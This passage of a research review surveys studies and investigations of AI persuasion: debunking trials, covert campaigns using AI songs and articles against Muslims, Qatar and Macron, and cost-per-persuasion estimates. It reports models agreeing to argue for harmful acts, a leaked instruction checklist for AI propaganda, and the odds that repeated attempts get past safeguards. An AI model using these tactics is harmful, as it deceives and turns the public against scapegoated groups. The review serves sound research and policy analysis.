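The method of these experiments comes from earlier work with the opposite aim. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which presented evidence against the theory. Their belief fell by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. Many psychologists had assumed that such beliefs resist evidence because they meet deep needs.

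*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested why the AI conversations worked by removing one feature at a time, in two experiments with 2,193 believers. In the first experiment, the ordinary conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points. It worked about as well when the researchers warned participants that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate or had the AI write half as much. Only telling the AI to persuade without facts or reasoning made a clear difference, cutting the effect to 3.8 points. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, so the other features may matter a little.

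In the second experiment, a single message tailored to the person's own reasons had an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect (plausible range 58% to 101%). A group answering an accusation could therefore achieve much of that effect by email, if it knew why each person believed the accusation. Costello and colleagues think humans might be similarly effective if they had comparable evidence.

After a sudden crisis, rumours spread quickly and there is less evidence to counter them. Within a week of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, half of Americans had heard that it was staged, and 38% had heard that Democratic operatives planned it. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested debunking through AI conversations with 472 people who held a conspiratorial view of the attack, in the days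 after it happened, and with 1,042 people after the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Both times, the debunking conversation lowered belief by about 7 points compared with a chat about an irrelevant topic. It lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than a list of 15 verified facts did.

Little was known about the man who shot at Trump, so the AI used less evidence than usual and more often urged people not to jump to conclusions. Because its knowledge of recent events was unreliable, the AI also wrongly told participants in 34 of the conversations about Kirk that he had not been murdered. The conversations about Kirk had no effect on support for political violence, but that support was already low, at about 12 on a 100-point scale.

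### Hostile beliefs about Jews and immigrants

Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, tested whether AI could weaken belief in accusations against a real minority. The Anti-Defamation League, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, published the study. In January 2025, the researchers recruited 1,224 Americans who believed at least one of six antisemitic theories, such as the claim that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. Some discussed their belief with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued against it. Others chatted about working from home, and a third group only read that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory.

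The debunking conversation lowered belief by 13.1 points compared with the unrelated chat and by 9.3 points compared with the bare warning. Similar conversations lowered belief in ordinary conspiracy theories by about as much, so evidence can weaken these beliefs despite the centuries of prejudice behind them. The effect was somewhat weaker among the most antisemitic participants.

Feelings toward Jews changed less than beliefs. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average rating of Jews rose by about 1 point, which may be due to chance. But among the 266 people who had rated Jews below 50, the average rose by 7.3 points. About half of the changes in belief, and in this group's feelings, were still detectable a month later.

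Rabb and colleagues conclude that false accusations help to cause prejudice as well as express it. They also cite a small British experiment in which reading the false claim that Jews had stayed away from work on September 11 made people more prejudiced. An AI that promoted such a story might therefore increase hostility as well as belief. But their own trial tested only debunking, and it changed feelings only among people who already disliked Jews.

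A trial on immigrants did include a hostile chatbot. In *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?* (Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst, 2026), 658 white Americans not of Latin American descent talked to GPT-4o about immigrants from Latin America. One version of the chatbot presented the immigrants as fellow Americans, and another as both Latin American and American. A third stressed that their culture was separate and incompatible, to test whether such a chatbot could deepen divisions. A control group discussed technology.

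The two inclusive versions made people less likely to see immigrants as a separate group, and people were more willing to act on immigrants' behalf afterward. But the conversations had no significant direct effect on what people did or how much they valued diversity. The hostile version accused immigrants of being different rather than of causing a particular harm, so even this trial provides little evidence about blame.

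### Reducing polarisation and answering hate speech

AI can also be used to try to moderate people's views. In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) told GPT-4o to move people toward the middle of a 7-point scale on American support for Ukraine. Among 811 participants, GPT-4o reduced polarisation by about 20 percentage points compared with a control chatbot, and some of the effect remained a month later. However, Walter had told the control chatbot to make people more confident in their existing opinions, so part of the difference may come from the control group becoming more entrenched.

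A second experiment tested persuasion on how many immigrants the United States should admit. It compared the AI with human persuaders, who could earn a $1 bonus, and with a plain list of the same arguments. Polarisation fell by about 10 percentage points in all three groups, with no significant difference between them. But the experiment had no untreated group, and it excluded everyone who started with a middle position. If some of the remaining participants answered carelessly the first time, their second answers would tend to look more moderate even without any persuasion.

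None of the three methods significantly changed how much money participants gave to someone who disagreed with them about immigration. But Walter's chatbots argued about policy, and a different kind of conversation may do more to improve how people feel about their opponents. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) reports that people became less hostile toward the other party after talking to an AI that played one of its supporters.

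The people in all these conversations had agreed to have them. *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech* (Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel, 2024) instead reports an experiment, run in the summer of 2024, on 2,664 users who had posted hateful messages on Twitter (now X). Some received a standard reply, and others received one that the language model Llama 3 wrote for their specific post. The replies either appealed to empathy or warned that such posts could have consequences for the poster. A control group received no reply.

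The standard warning worked best. Users who received it published about one hateful post fewer over the next two weeks than the control group, which averaged nine. The AI's tailored warning made no clear difference. The AI's appeals to empathy may have backfired, since only 3.7% of the users who received one deleted their original post, compared with 7.1% of those who received no reply. With so many comparisons, chance could explain some of these differences, but there is no sign in the results that tailoring helped.

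Bär and colleagues suggest that users may have recognised the tailored replies as AI-written and resented them. Better writing might help. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (Cima, Miaschi and colleagues, 2026) compared 36 ways of generating replies to toxic comments on Reddit. Raters found replies more persuasive when they took account of both the conversation and the user's earlier comments, while several other kinds of tailoring made the replies worse. But the raters had not written the toxic comments. A single reply from a stranger also gives an AI little room to present evidence, and an angry user can ignore it. Participants in the debunking trials, by contrast, were answering a survey and had already explained what they believed and why.

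## Documented campaigns that used AI content against a group

In most of the trials, people agreed to talk to a chatbot that tried to change their minds. The best-documented real campaigns used AI more simply, to make pictures, songs, articles and artificial presenters. Investigators can study what a campaign published, whom it accused and occasionally what instructions it gave the AI, but they rarely know what the audience believed before and after seeing the material.

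### An old plot with a new culprit

*Manufacturing the "Great Replacement"* (Jones and Dsouza, 2026) describes a political messaging campaign that hid who was behind it. The campaign began in October 2023, was still buying advertisements three years later and targeted people in 30 countries, mostly in Europe. Its European messages drew on the Great Replacement, a conspiracy theory in which a hidden elite deliberately replaces white Europeans with immigrants, especially Muslims. In antisemitic versions the elite is Jewish, and believers often name the financier George Soros as its leader. The campaign repeated the theory but named Qatar as the leader instead of Soros.

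According to Jones and Dsouza, the campaign's early Facebook ads urged Sheikha Moza, the mother of Qatar's emir, to help free the Israeli hostages in Gaza. Later ads called for boycotts of Qatar Airways, Harrods and the football club Paris Saint-Germain. The ads began to warn that Qatar was "Islamising" Europe only after that. This order suggests that whoever ran the campaign mainly wanted to damage Qatar, and used existing hostility to Muslim immigration to do it. Muslims and migrants were still targets, since the campaign only replaced the supposed mastermind with Qatar.

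Jones (2026) gives a French example in a Bluesky thread. A page called Défendons la laïcité ("Let's defend secularism") ran 200 ads that reached 8.7 million people. Its first slogans told people to leave religion at home, an idea with wide support in France. Later slogans equated Qatari money with Islamic immigration.

Two models of scapegoating help explain why Qatar is a convenient target for the accusation of organising migration to Europe. It is rich enough to seem capable of such a plan, as Glick's model requires. Its citizens have no votes in Europe, so in Glaeser's model accusing them carries little political risk. Some criticism of Qatar's political influence may be fair, but that doesn't make it the organiser of migration to Europe.

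The Lebanese branch of the campaign is a closer example of steering a grievance, because it concerned a specific harm that several parties had helped cause. Its accounts blamed Iran and the armed group Hezbollah for dragging Lebanon into war, and Jones and Dsouza point out that the accounts left Israel out of the story. Hezbollah did fight in that war, so the accusation had some basis. Like the landlords' association in the invented town, the campaign misled people mainly by omitting another culprit.

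### How much of the campaign AI made

In a Bluesky summary, Jones (2026) writes that the campaign used AI to make images and songs. The songs were parodies that treated the mere presence of Muslims as a conquest. The campaign also spoofed video games and music festivals, and added its own branding to re-edited film of real protests and migrants. In Lebanon, AI-made videos from 2026 thanked Iran "for destroying the South".

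AI supplied only part of the material, and much of the operation relied on older methods. The operation used 72 campaign names on 64 Facebook page identities, at least 24 fake Wikipedia accounts, billboards in Times Square and Lebanon, and a petition from a human rights group that did not exist. The audience figures cover all the advertising, including ads without AI content, so they don't measure how many people the AI content reached.

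A mocking song is also very different from a chatbot that answers a person's objections with evidence, so the large effects in the conversation trials are a poor guide to what these ads achieved. The songs may have worked more like the excuses that Bursztyn and colleagues studied, by making hostility to Muslims seem like a joke that many people share, but nobody appears to have tested this.

### What an exposure is

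Jones and Dsouza recorded 533 million exposures, a figure that combines three different measures:

| Source | Number | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial ad tracker, 17 pages | 262 million | Impressions |
| 189 YouTube videos | 132 million | Views |
| 1,473 Facebook ads | 94.7 million | Reach |
| 359 TikTok ads | 72.2 million | Reach |
| 105 videos on one TikTok account | 5.6 million | Views |

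An impression is one display of an ad, so a person who sees the same ad ten times adds ten impressions. Reach is a platform's estimate of how many people saw an ad at least once, but adding up the reach of many ads counts a person once for each ad they saw. A view is a video play, and the viewer may have been waiting for the ad to end. The rows add up to 566.5 million, more than the reported total, probably because Jones and Dsouza removed some overlap between the tracker's figures and Facebook's. They also estimate a total of 831 million including ads missing from the archives.

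The number of exposures can be much larger than the number of people reached. In Britain, the campaign had 154 million exposures, more than twice the country's population. Nobody knows how many times the average person who saw it did so. An average of 20 times would mean it reached fewer than 8 million people there, and an average of five would mean about 31 million.

Comparisons with other campaigns have the same problem. Jones compares the 533 million with the 288 million impressions of Russia's activity on Twitter in 2016, while noting that platforms count audiences differently. The campaign was clearly very large, but the 533 million combines impressions, reach and views, so it can't be used to establish that the campaign was almost twice as large as Russia's, which was measured in impressions alone.

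### How people responded

There is little evidence of how the campaign affected its audience. Middle East Eye's *Smear campaign targeted Qatar with deepfake videos and ads* reports that Jones and Dsouza read more than 400 Facebook comments on a British ad from the first phase of the campaign. Some were Islamophobic, some fatalistic about cultural change, and some endorsed the Great Replacement. But people who comment on an ad usually have strong opinions already, and the comments don't show what they thought before they saw the ad. The fake human rights group's petition collected more than 7,500 signatures, which shows that the campaign got some people to act, but not that it changed whom they blamed.

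Other people were only annoyed by the ads. Jones (2026), in *Revealed*, describes a user of a Reddit forum for British school exams who found one on a revision website and complained in October 2025 that the ads were "getting out of hand". That viewing counts toward the campaign's audience as much as one that converted somebody.

Jones also points out that the ads ran in Britain during the winter and spring before the riots of summer 2024. After an attacker killed three girls in Southport on 29 July, rioters scapegoated people who had nothing to do with the killings, targeting asylum seekers' accommodation and harassing Muslims. Only timing links the ads to the riots, and according to Jones's summary, the campaign stopped buying British ads on 17 May, more than ten weeks before the attack. Even in Lin and colleagues' trial, where people had a conversation with an AI, two thirds of the effect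 disappeared within six weeks.

In *The Weaponisation of AI*, Buarque (2025) goes further and writes that AI played a "key role" in the riots. That claim covers AI broadly, including the algorithms that recommend posts to users. These algorithms can spread rumours written by humans, so their influence would not show that AI-generated content turned anyone against Muslims.

The first phase ended around the middle of May 2024, when Meta removed the original network, and this could have provided a better test. Pollsters could have asked people every week whom they blamed for Europe's problems, both in Britain and in a country the ads never reached. If blame on Qatar had then dropped only in Britain, that would have suggested that the ads had been working. However, the British general election campaign began a few days later and could also have changed opinions.

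### Who was behind it

Jones and Dsouza know more about who bought the ads than about who commissioned them. The buyers used accounts and companies in Vietnam, Brazil and Belgium. The man in Vietnam said he had sold his services to someone through the messaging app Telegram. Jones called Vietnam "simply a proxy" in an AFP report carried by Al-Monitor (2024).

Several technical clues point to Israel. YAC News' *Covert campaign traced to Israel pushed the far right's "Great Replacement" myth* (2026), an article from an activist outlet, lists Hebrew folder names in the campaign's files, a Sunday-to-Thursday working week and an Israeli internet address exposed during a Wikipedia editing session. These clues are evidence of where some of the people who made the material worked, but not of who paid them. On their own site, Jones and Dsouza describe the ultimate client as unknown. Jones nevertheless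 attributes the campaign to "Israel-backed entities" in a thread about European elections, a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

The timing of the ads is also weak evidence of their purpose. About two thirds of the exposures recorded in Germany in 2026 came in the ten weeks before an election in the state of Saxony-Anhalt, which looks like an attempt to influence voters. In France, the campaign had 37 million exposures in the months before September's Senate election. But local officials, not the public, elect French senators, so YouTube ads would have been a very inefficient way to influence that vote.

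### A French campaign that chose its culprits in advance

Investigators usually have to infer a campaign's aims from what it published, but *Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) documents some of the actual instructions behind one. The study covers 2,646 French articles from 84 websites that imitated news outlets and belonged to a pro-Russian operation known as Storm-1516. The operators had used AI to rewrite existing news stories, and they left the AI's comments on its task in 238 of the articles (9%), across 50 of the 84 sites. Both counts are approximate because the researchers used another language model to find the comments and did not compare its results with human judgements.

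One article, about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, included a complete checklist of instructions for the AI. The AI had to rewrite the original in French, remove all mentions of other media, condemn President Macron, President Zelensky and Ukraine's military leaders, and speak well of Vladimir Putin. If the original mentioned France's economic problems, the AI had to stress them. The AI wrote that it had added a criticism of global economic systems to its attack on Macron even though the original did not mention the French economy.

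Another article blamed Macron's government for ignoring thefts of expensive bicycles and "exacerbating an already critical economic situation". A president has some responsibility for the economy, so criticising Macron for its problems isn't necessarily scapegoating. These articles are suspicious because the operators had decided to blame him before they knew what each story was about, so he is at fault whether the reader is angry about prices, crime or a scandal.

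The full checklist appears in only one article, so the evidence that similar rules governed the others is indirect. Icard and colleagues compared the articles with 2,385 human-written ones from French news sources on similar subjects:

| Measure | Human-written news | Propaganda sites |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of sentences with a quotation | 32% | 11% |
| Articles sharing over half their sentences with another | 2.5% | 10% |
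| Tone | Steadier | More negative, increasingly so toward the end |

These differences are what the checklist would produce. However, the two sets differ in authorship and purpose, and a human propagandist might also quote fewer people and end on a darker note. Icard and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of authorship from those of purpose.

They also had seven language models rewrite the articles to test which model the operators had used. A model tends to change AI-written text less than human-written text. Three models from Meta's Llama 3 family changed the propaganda less than the news, which would be expected if that family had produced it. But two models based on a different system, Mistral, did the same. The test is therefore better evidence that AI wrote the articles than of which AI did. Operators can run both kinds of model on their own computers without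 asking a company for access.

In this campaign, AI probably wrote most of the text, while people chose the targets. The study provides unusually direct evidence of intent but does not measure whether anyone read or believed the articles. All the websites have since shut down.

### Artificial experts and content made for money

AI can also generate a presenter to deliver an accusation. Euronews' *AI-generated 'experts' make up large network of German political videos* (2026) reports that researchers identified 47 YouTube channels on which artificial presenters discussed wars, geopolitics and German politics. The videos had more than 7.5 million views. A fake expert might make an accusation seem more respectable, as the criminologist's credentials may have done in the experiment on defunding the police. But a video about German politics doesn't necessarily blame anybody, so the number of channels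 indicates how widespread these videos are but isn't evidence of scapegoating.

Similar networks can grow much larger. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes more than two dozen channels that used synthetic hosts and narration to imitate news reports and sometimes included made-up events. They had close to two million subscribers. Such a network can make money from attention regardless of its owners' views on the wars it covers.

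People can also spread hostility to a minority for money. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) traced Britain Today, a Facebook page with 192,000 followers, to a creator in Pakistan who ran it for income rather than out of belief. The page used AI content and spread the Great Replacement theory, and its accounts published memes calling for the deportation of all Muslims from the UK. Muslims were a convenient target because posts against them attracted viewers. In Glaeser's model, politicians supply hatred to win votes, but here the platform's payments gave someone with no interest in British elections a reason to supply it. Meta deleted the accounts after the journalists reported them.

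The content alone would not have revealed who was behind the posts, because a post about the Great Replacement looks much the same whether it comes from a covert foreign campaign, a believer or someone paid per view.

### Parties that publish AI content openly

Political parties can publish AI content openly. *Right-Wing AI-Generated Content in Politics and Election Campaigns* (2026), a news item from ZeMKI, a research centre at the University of Bremen, reports that the social scientist Simon Kruschinski analysed about 69,000 AI-generated posts from the 2025 German election campaign. About 7% (roughly 4,800) came from accounts of the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD). The communication researcher Stephanie Geise found three recurring patterns across all 69,000 posts: flattering stereotypes, hostile stereotypes and attacks on political opponents.

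Hostile stereotypes are the closest of these to scapegoating, though a picture can insult a group without blaming it for anything in particular. The analysis started with AI-generated posts, so it doesn't show what share of the AfD's messages used AI. Other accounts published 93% of the posts, and those accounts don't necessarily belong to rival parties.

A British campaign appealed to grievance more directly. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported in March 2026 on Danny Bones, an AI-generated rapper funded by a political party. His songs deal with poverty and high taxes as well as immigration, and one suggests that immigration is a deliberate plot. A listener struggling to pay the bills therefore hears about both a real problem and an imaginary conspiracy in his music. His four tracks had more than 250,000 streams on Spotify, and short clips of them had 2.7 million views on other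 platforms. People who stream a song have usually chosen to hear it, so many of his listeners probably already agree with him. Persuading them would matter less than encouraging them to act, as the AI did with existing supporters in the petition experiments.

### Other political colours

Most of these campaigns were right-wing or pro-Russian, which may reflect who makes such content or which campaigns researchers and journalists choose to investigate. The plot itself can appeal to either the left or the right. *The Great Agreement* (Swanson, 2026) describes a theory, taken up by commentators on both sides, that Israel is secretly directing the migration of Moroccans. In the right-wing version the migrants are still a menace, while in the left-wing version they are victims and Israel is the only villain. The theory apparently spread without any particular help from AI.

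Campaigns have now used Qatar, Soros and Israel as the target in the same story. Changing the target required only a new name and a few supporting details. A language model could supply these in seconds, but people were swapping targets this way long before such models existed.

### How common AI content is

AI propaganda is less common than a few striking cases can make it look. In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) looked for AI-generated content in the websites, emails and posts of 12,977 American candidates from 2023 to 2025. Their detection tools flagged 7.6% of about 30,000 text samples and 6.1% of about 105,000 images. Republicans used slightly more AI than Democrats, a difference of 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1.

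The 6% figure for the candidates' images is very uncertain. Gueorguieva and colleagues tested their image detector on 340 pictures, half of which an earlier study had classified as AI-generated. The detector missed about a third of those and wrongly flagged about one in ten of the others. False alarms alone could therefore account for the whole 6%, but the true share could also be higher because the detector misses so many AI-generated images.

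Voters would seldom have learned from the candidates that content was AI-made. The researchers found only one disclosure across all the campaign websites, and none in a sample of 505 posts with images that the detector had flagged. But a detector can only estimate how a text or picture was made, and its results don't distinguish a candidate who uses AI to tidy up a page about road repairs from one who uses it to vilify immigrants.

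### More output without more persuasion

ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch* summarises a study by Morgan Wack and colleagues of DCWeekly, a propaganda website in a Russian-backed network. The study compared the site's articles from before and after it adopted AI tools. Afterward, the site roughly doubled its output, and its articles remained about as persuasive as before.

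Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* reaches a similar conclusion about several operations, including CopyCop, the network of websites that Icard and colleagues studied. AI helped operators produce content faster and at larger scale, but the quality stayed low. The songs and memes in the Qatar campaign also suggest that operators often want large amounts of simple material more than careful arguments. Newer models could raise the quality, since those in the conversation trials argue far better than anything on these websites. For now, publishing twice as many equally persuasive articles helps an operator only if people see the extra ones.

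## Studies of reach, audience distrust and model refusal

An advertisement for a political chatbot works only if people stop scrolling, open a chat and keep typing. The conversation trials paid people to take part, so their results don't show how many people a campaign could reach. The audience may also distrust AI, or the model may refuse to argue the campaign's case.

### What it costs to persuade one person

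The political scientist John Zaller described persuasion as a two-step process in which people receive a message and then accept or reject it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) measured both steps in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. In their first experiment, 5,198 Americans watched an unrelated video, watched a teacher argue for letting illegal immigrants pay lower college fees, or discussed that policy with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The teacher and the chatbot each immediately increased support by about 13 percentage points, of which about 5 points remained five weeks later. A second experiment compared a newer model with ordinary campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds and also found no advantage for the chatbot.

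Chen and colleagues then estimated what each method would cost outside a survey. They asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of its effect the video would keep as an unskippable YouTube ad. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. The researchers used the lowest, which shrinks the lasting effect from 5 percentage points to 0.05, or one person in 2,000. Campaign professionals put the price of such ads at $50 per thousand showings, or 5 cents each, so persuading one person would cost 2,000 × $0.05 = $100.

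To price the chatbot, the researchers recruited people in three ways:

| Recruitment | Cost per conversation | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|
| Meta ad, no reward | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta ad offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Paid survey panel | $2.39 | $48 |

The last column assumes that each conversation has the full lasting effect of 5 points, so one in 20 conversations persuades somebody. The AI cost only about 5 cents per conversation. Nearly all the money went on getting people to talk to it, so a cheaper model would barely reduce the total cost.

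The chatbot looks cheaper than the video mainly because the calculation assumes that the chatbot keeps all of its survey effect in real life, while the video keeps 1%. If the video kept 14%, it would cost about $7 per person persuaded, far less than any of the figures for the chatbot. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, since people recruited through Meta engaged with it less than survey participants did. The $53 figure also includes conversations in which the person wrote only one message. Without those, it would be about $74.

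Chatbots have become more persuasive since then. In Chen and colleagues' 2026 experiments, newer models increased support for the same policy by about 20 points, up from 13. The researchers didn't publish a new cost estimate, but if the lasting effect grew in proportion, the cost per person persuaded would fall by about a third. The new cost would still be several times the $7 for a video.

### A calculation for a million adults

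Suppose the landlords' association from the invented town expands to a region of a million adults and advertises a chatbot that blames newcomers for high rents. The table shows the campaign's stages, from the ad to people's opinions five weeks later.

| Step | Number used | Basis | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live in the region | 1,000,000 | Assumed | 1,000,000 |
| See the ad | 50% | Assumed | 500,000 |
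| Write at least two messages to the chatbot | 0.88% | Measured: 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta ad offering $1 | 4,420 |
| Change their minds at once | 13 points | Measured for the college policy in a survey; assumed to hold for blame and outside surveys | 575 |
| Still hold the new view after five weeks | 5 ÷ 13, or 38% | Measured for the college policy; assumed to hold for blame | 220 |

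The campaign ends with about 220 more people blaming newcomers, or 0.02% of the adults. At the same rates, the increase would be six or seven people in the original town of 30,000. Showing the same 500,000 people a video ad that lastingly persuaded 5% of viewers in a survey would instead win over 250 of them on the lowest expert estimate and 3,500 on the median one. A weak message can therefore persuade more people than a strong one if far more people see it.

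A more persuasive model would change this result much less than a larger audience would. Raising the immediate effect from 13 points to 20 would increase the final number from 220 to about 340. If 20% of those who saw the ad talked to the chatbot, the final number would be 5,000.

An advertised chatbot is unlikely to get 20%, but people already consult chatbots without any advertisement. In their 2025 study, Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six leading chatbots had 121 million daily users in March of that year. If half of the million adults used one assistant and a fifth of those asked it why rents are high, whoever controlled its answers would have 100,000 conversations without buying an ad. In their 2026 paper, Chen and colleagues warn about malicious actors gaining control of systems that people rely on for political information. This risk is the best reason not to be too reassured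 by the 220, although few political groups could take over a major assistant.

The calculation also leaves out content that people see without opting in, such as the AI songs and memes in the Qatar campaign. Both papers mention that flooding social media might work better than conversation. AI lowers the cost of making such content but not the price of ad space, so it would save the most money for campaigns whose posts spread without payment.

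### Warnings that a chatbot is biased

People who do start a conversation may discount what the chatbot tells them. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested this on 2,144 Americans who held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that every job an immigrant takes leaves one fewer for citizens. ChatGPT then argued for the economists' view over three rounds.

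Before the conversation, participants saw either a blank screen or one of three messages. The first warned that AI systems can be biased, without naming a direction. The second warned that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the political party the participant opposed. The third added true information about the political ties of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

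The conversation lowered agreement with the mistaken belief by 1.20 points on a 0-to-4 scale after the blank screen. The general warning made no clear difference. The second message cut the effect by 23%, to 0.93 points, and the third cut it by 28%, to 0.86. After the blank screen, 34.4% of people gave up their belief entirely, compared with 22.1% after the third message. These people stayed engaged in the conversation, writing more and arguing more than the control group.

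Distrust therefore offers some protection, but even the strongest warning left nearly three quarters of the effect intact. A standard notice that AI can make mistakes would probably do even less, because the general warning in this experiment did almost nothing.

The chatbot in this experiment was correcting mistaken beliefs, so the warnings helped those beliefs survive. A campaign that blames immigrants for lost jobs could exploit this by telling its supporters that ChatGPT is biased against their side. The politician in Szeidl and Szucs's model uses a similar tactic when he persuades voters that his critics are conspiring against him. Such a warning might not hurt the campaign's own chatbot, which the campaign could present as loyal to the audience's party.

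### Foreign labels

In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) tested whether people resist a chatbot they believe comes from a rival country. In April 2026, 403 Americans debated either government surveillance or the effects of social media with a chatbot that took the opposite side. The chatbot was always GPT-4o, but half of the participants read that it was DiscoveryAI, from an American company, and half that it was ZhengheAI, from a Chinese one.

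Before the conversation, participants thought the Chinese model less honest and well-meaning than the American one, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but equally competent. Their opinions still moved about 10 points out of 100 toward the chatbot's position, and the label made no detectable difference to the shift.

This result may be compatible with the experiment on bias warnings, although the two seem to clash. Liu and colleagues could rule out only differences larger than about 0.28 standard deviations, and the strongest bias warning had an effect of 0.22. But a second kind of test they ran favoured no difference by about 12 to 1. If the label has no effect, that may be because it described a new Chinese product in flattering terms and didn't suggest that the chatbot was slanted against participants. A notice that a hostile government had paid for the chatbot might make people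 more resistant.

Knowing that they are talking to a machine may not make people harder to persuade. In the first of their 2025 experiments, Chen and colleagues had the chatbot introduce itself to some participants as a human and to others as an AI, and it was equally persuasive to both groups.

### Disapproval of AI campaigning

AI may still damage the reputation of whoever uses it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, surveyed 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain. Each participant named an issue they cared about and read about a campaign on the opposite side that wanted to contact them. The researchers randomly varied whether a person or a chatbot would make contact, and whether the aim was to inform or to persuade. The table shows how much the chatbot changed average answers on 7-point scales, compared with a human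 campaigner:

| Outcome | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | +0.02 | −0.03 |
| Acceptability | −0.58 | −0.55 |
| Expected benefit | −0.44 | −0.31 |
| Sense of a threat to one's freedom | +0.19 | +0.27 |
| Intention to avoid future campaigns | +0.38 | +0.50 |
| Negative view of the organisation | +0.55 | +0.48 |

All the differences except those in the first row are statistically significant. People disliked the idea of AI campaigning and rated organisations that used it about 0.4 standard deviations lower, but they were no less willing to take part. In Britain, the AI had a relative advantage among people who usually avoid political conversations. A chatbot might therefore reach some people who would refuse to talk to a canvasser.

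Nobody in this study talked to a campaigner or a chatbot, and stated willingness predicts behaviour poorly. Average stated willingness was close to the middle of the scale in both countries, yet fewer than 1% of the people who saw the Meta ad had a proper conversation, even when offered a dollar.

A campaign can also escape disapproval by concealing who is behind it. A political party that openly uses a chatbot risks its reputation, but the client behind the Qatar campaign did not, because its identity was unknown. Public disapproval may therefore restrain open organisations more than covert ones.

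### Whether models agree to argue

Developers can train a model to refuse to argue for harmful claims. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Attempt to Persuade Evaluation, which tests how often models refuse. It contains 600 statements in six categories, ranging from harmless opinions to conspiracy theories and calls for mass murder. The test asks one model to persuade a simulated person who rejects the statement, and another model judges whether each message attempts to persuade. The judge agreed with the majority of three human raters on 84% of a sample. The test measures willingness, so it doesn't show whether the arguments would convince a real person.

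In a 2025 study, most of the models tested argued for nearly all the controversial claims and conspiracy theories. Many also argued for acts that almost everyone considers harmful. GPT-4o tried to persuade people to commit such acts in 59 of 100 cases, although it refused every direct request for help with the same acts. Its training against assisting crimes apparently did not cover encouraging them.

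In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (2026), Kowal, Timm and colleagues repeated the test with newer models in February 2026. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for the extreme acts. Gemini 3 Pro did so about 90% of the time when set to limited reasoning, and about 25% when it could reason at length. All three models have since been superseded, but the results show that developers can nearly eliminate this behaviour and that a new version can reintroduce it.

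Scapegoating has more in common with the conspiracy theories and controversial claims than with the calls for murder. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused to argue for conspiracy theories only 15% to 20% of the time. Of their successors, GPT-5.2 mostly resisted such requests in Costello and colleagues' experiment, while Claude Opus 4.6 complied.

Better training would not fully solve the problem, because an accusation against newcomers can look like ordinary politics. A model that refused to blame any group for high rents would also have to refuse a tenants' union with good evidence that landlords had fixed prices. To help the union but refuse a campaigner who blames newcomers, the model would need a rough estimate of how much each group had contributed to the increase, which economists dispute. The campaigner could also request only accurate figures on newcomers and housing, without asking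 for persuasion.

### What the companies forbid

AI companies also set rules for their customers. Fortune (2025) reported in April that OpenAI would stop testing new models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people. The company would instead rely on its terms of service and monitor how people used the models.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid customers from using its services for political campaigning, lobbying or election interference, or to manipulate or deceive people. They also forbid harassment, defamation and hate-based violence. OpenAI's help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as producing or distributing messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Campaigns may not use the AI to run public chatbots or adapt messages to different groups of voters, even if a person checks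 each message. They may use it to draft a speech or suggest slogans that a person will deliver.

If the landlords' association supported a candidate, its chatbot and its forty versions of the message would clearly break these rules. But a chatbot that only blames newcomers for high rents, without mentioning a candidate, party or ballot measure, may fall outside the definition of campaigning. The rules on lobbying or manipulation might still cover it, depending on how OpenAI interprets them. A mayor could make the same accusation in a speech that ChatGPT helped write.

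Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) barred users from promoting any candidate, party, issue or political position, promoting discrimination by race, religion or nationality, or spreading conspiracy stories aimed at a particular group. The rule on conspiracy stories comes closer to addressing scapegoating than any rule about elections does. Anthropic later dropped the general ban on campaign content and concentrated on deception and the targeting of individual voters.

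According to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), writing campaign content is now a legitimate use, while deceptive campaigns and fake content meant to influence politics remain forbidden. The company tested its models in simulated conversations with people trying to run influence operations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90% of the time and Opus 4.7 94% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 6% chance of getting past Opus 4.7, an operator who tried ten times would have a 46% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic also monitors use of its models for such operations, so the operator might lose access first.

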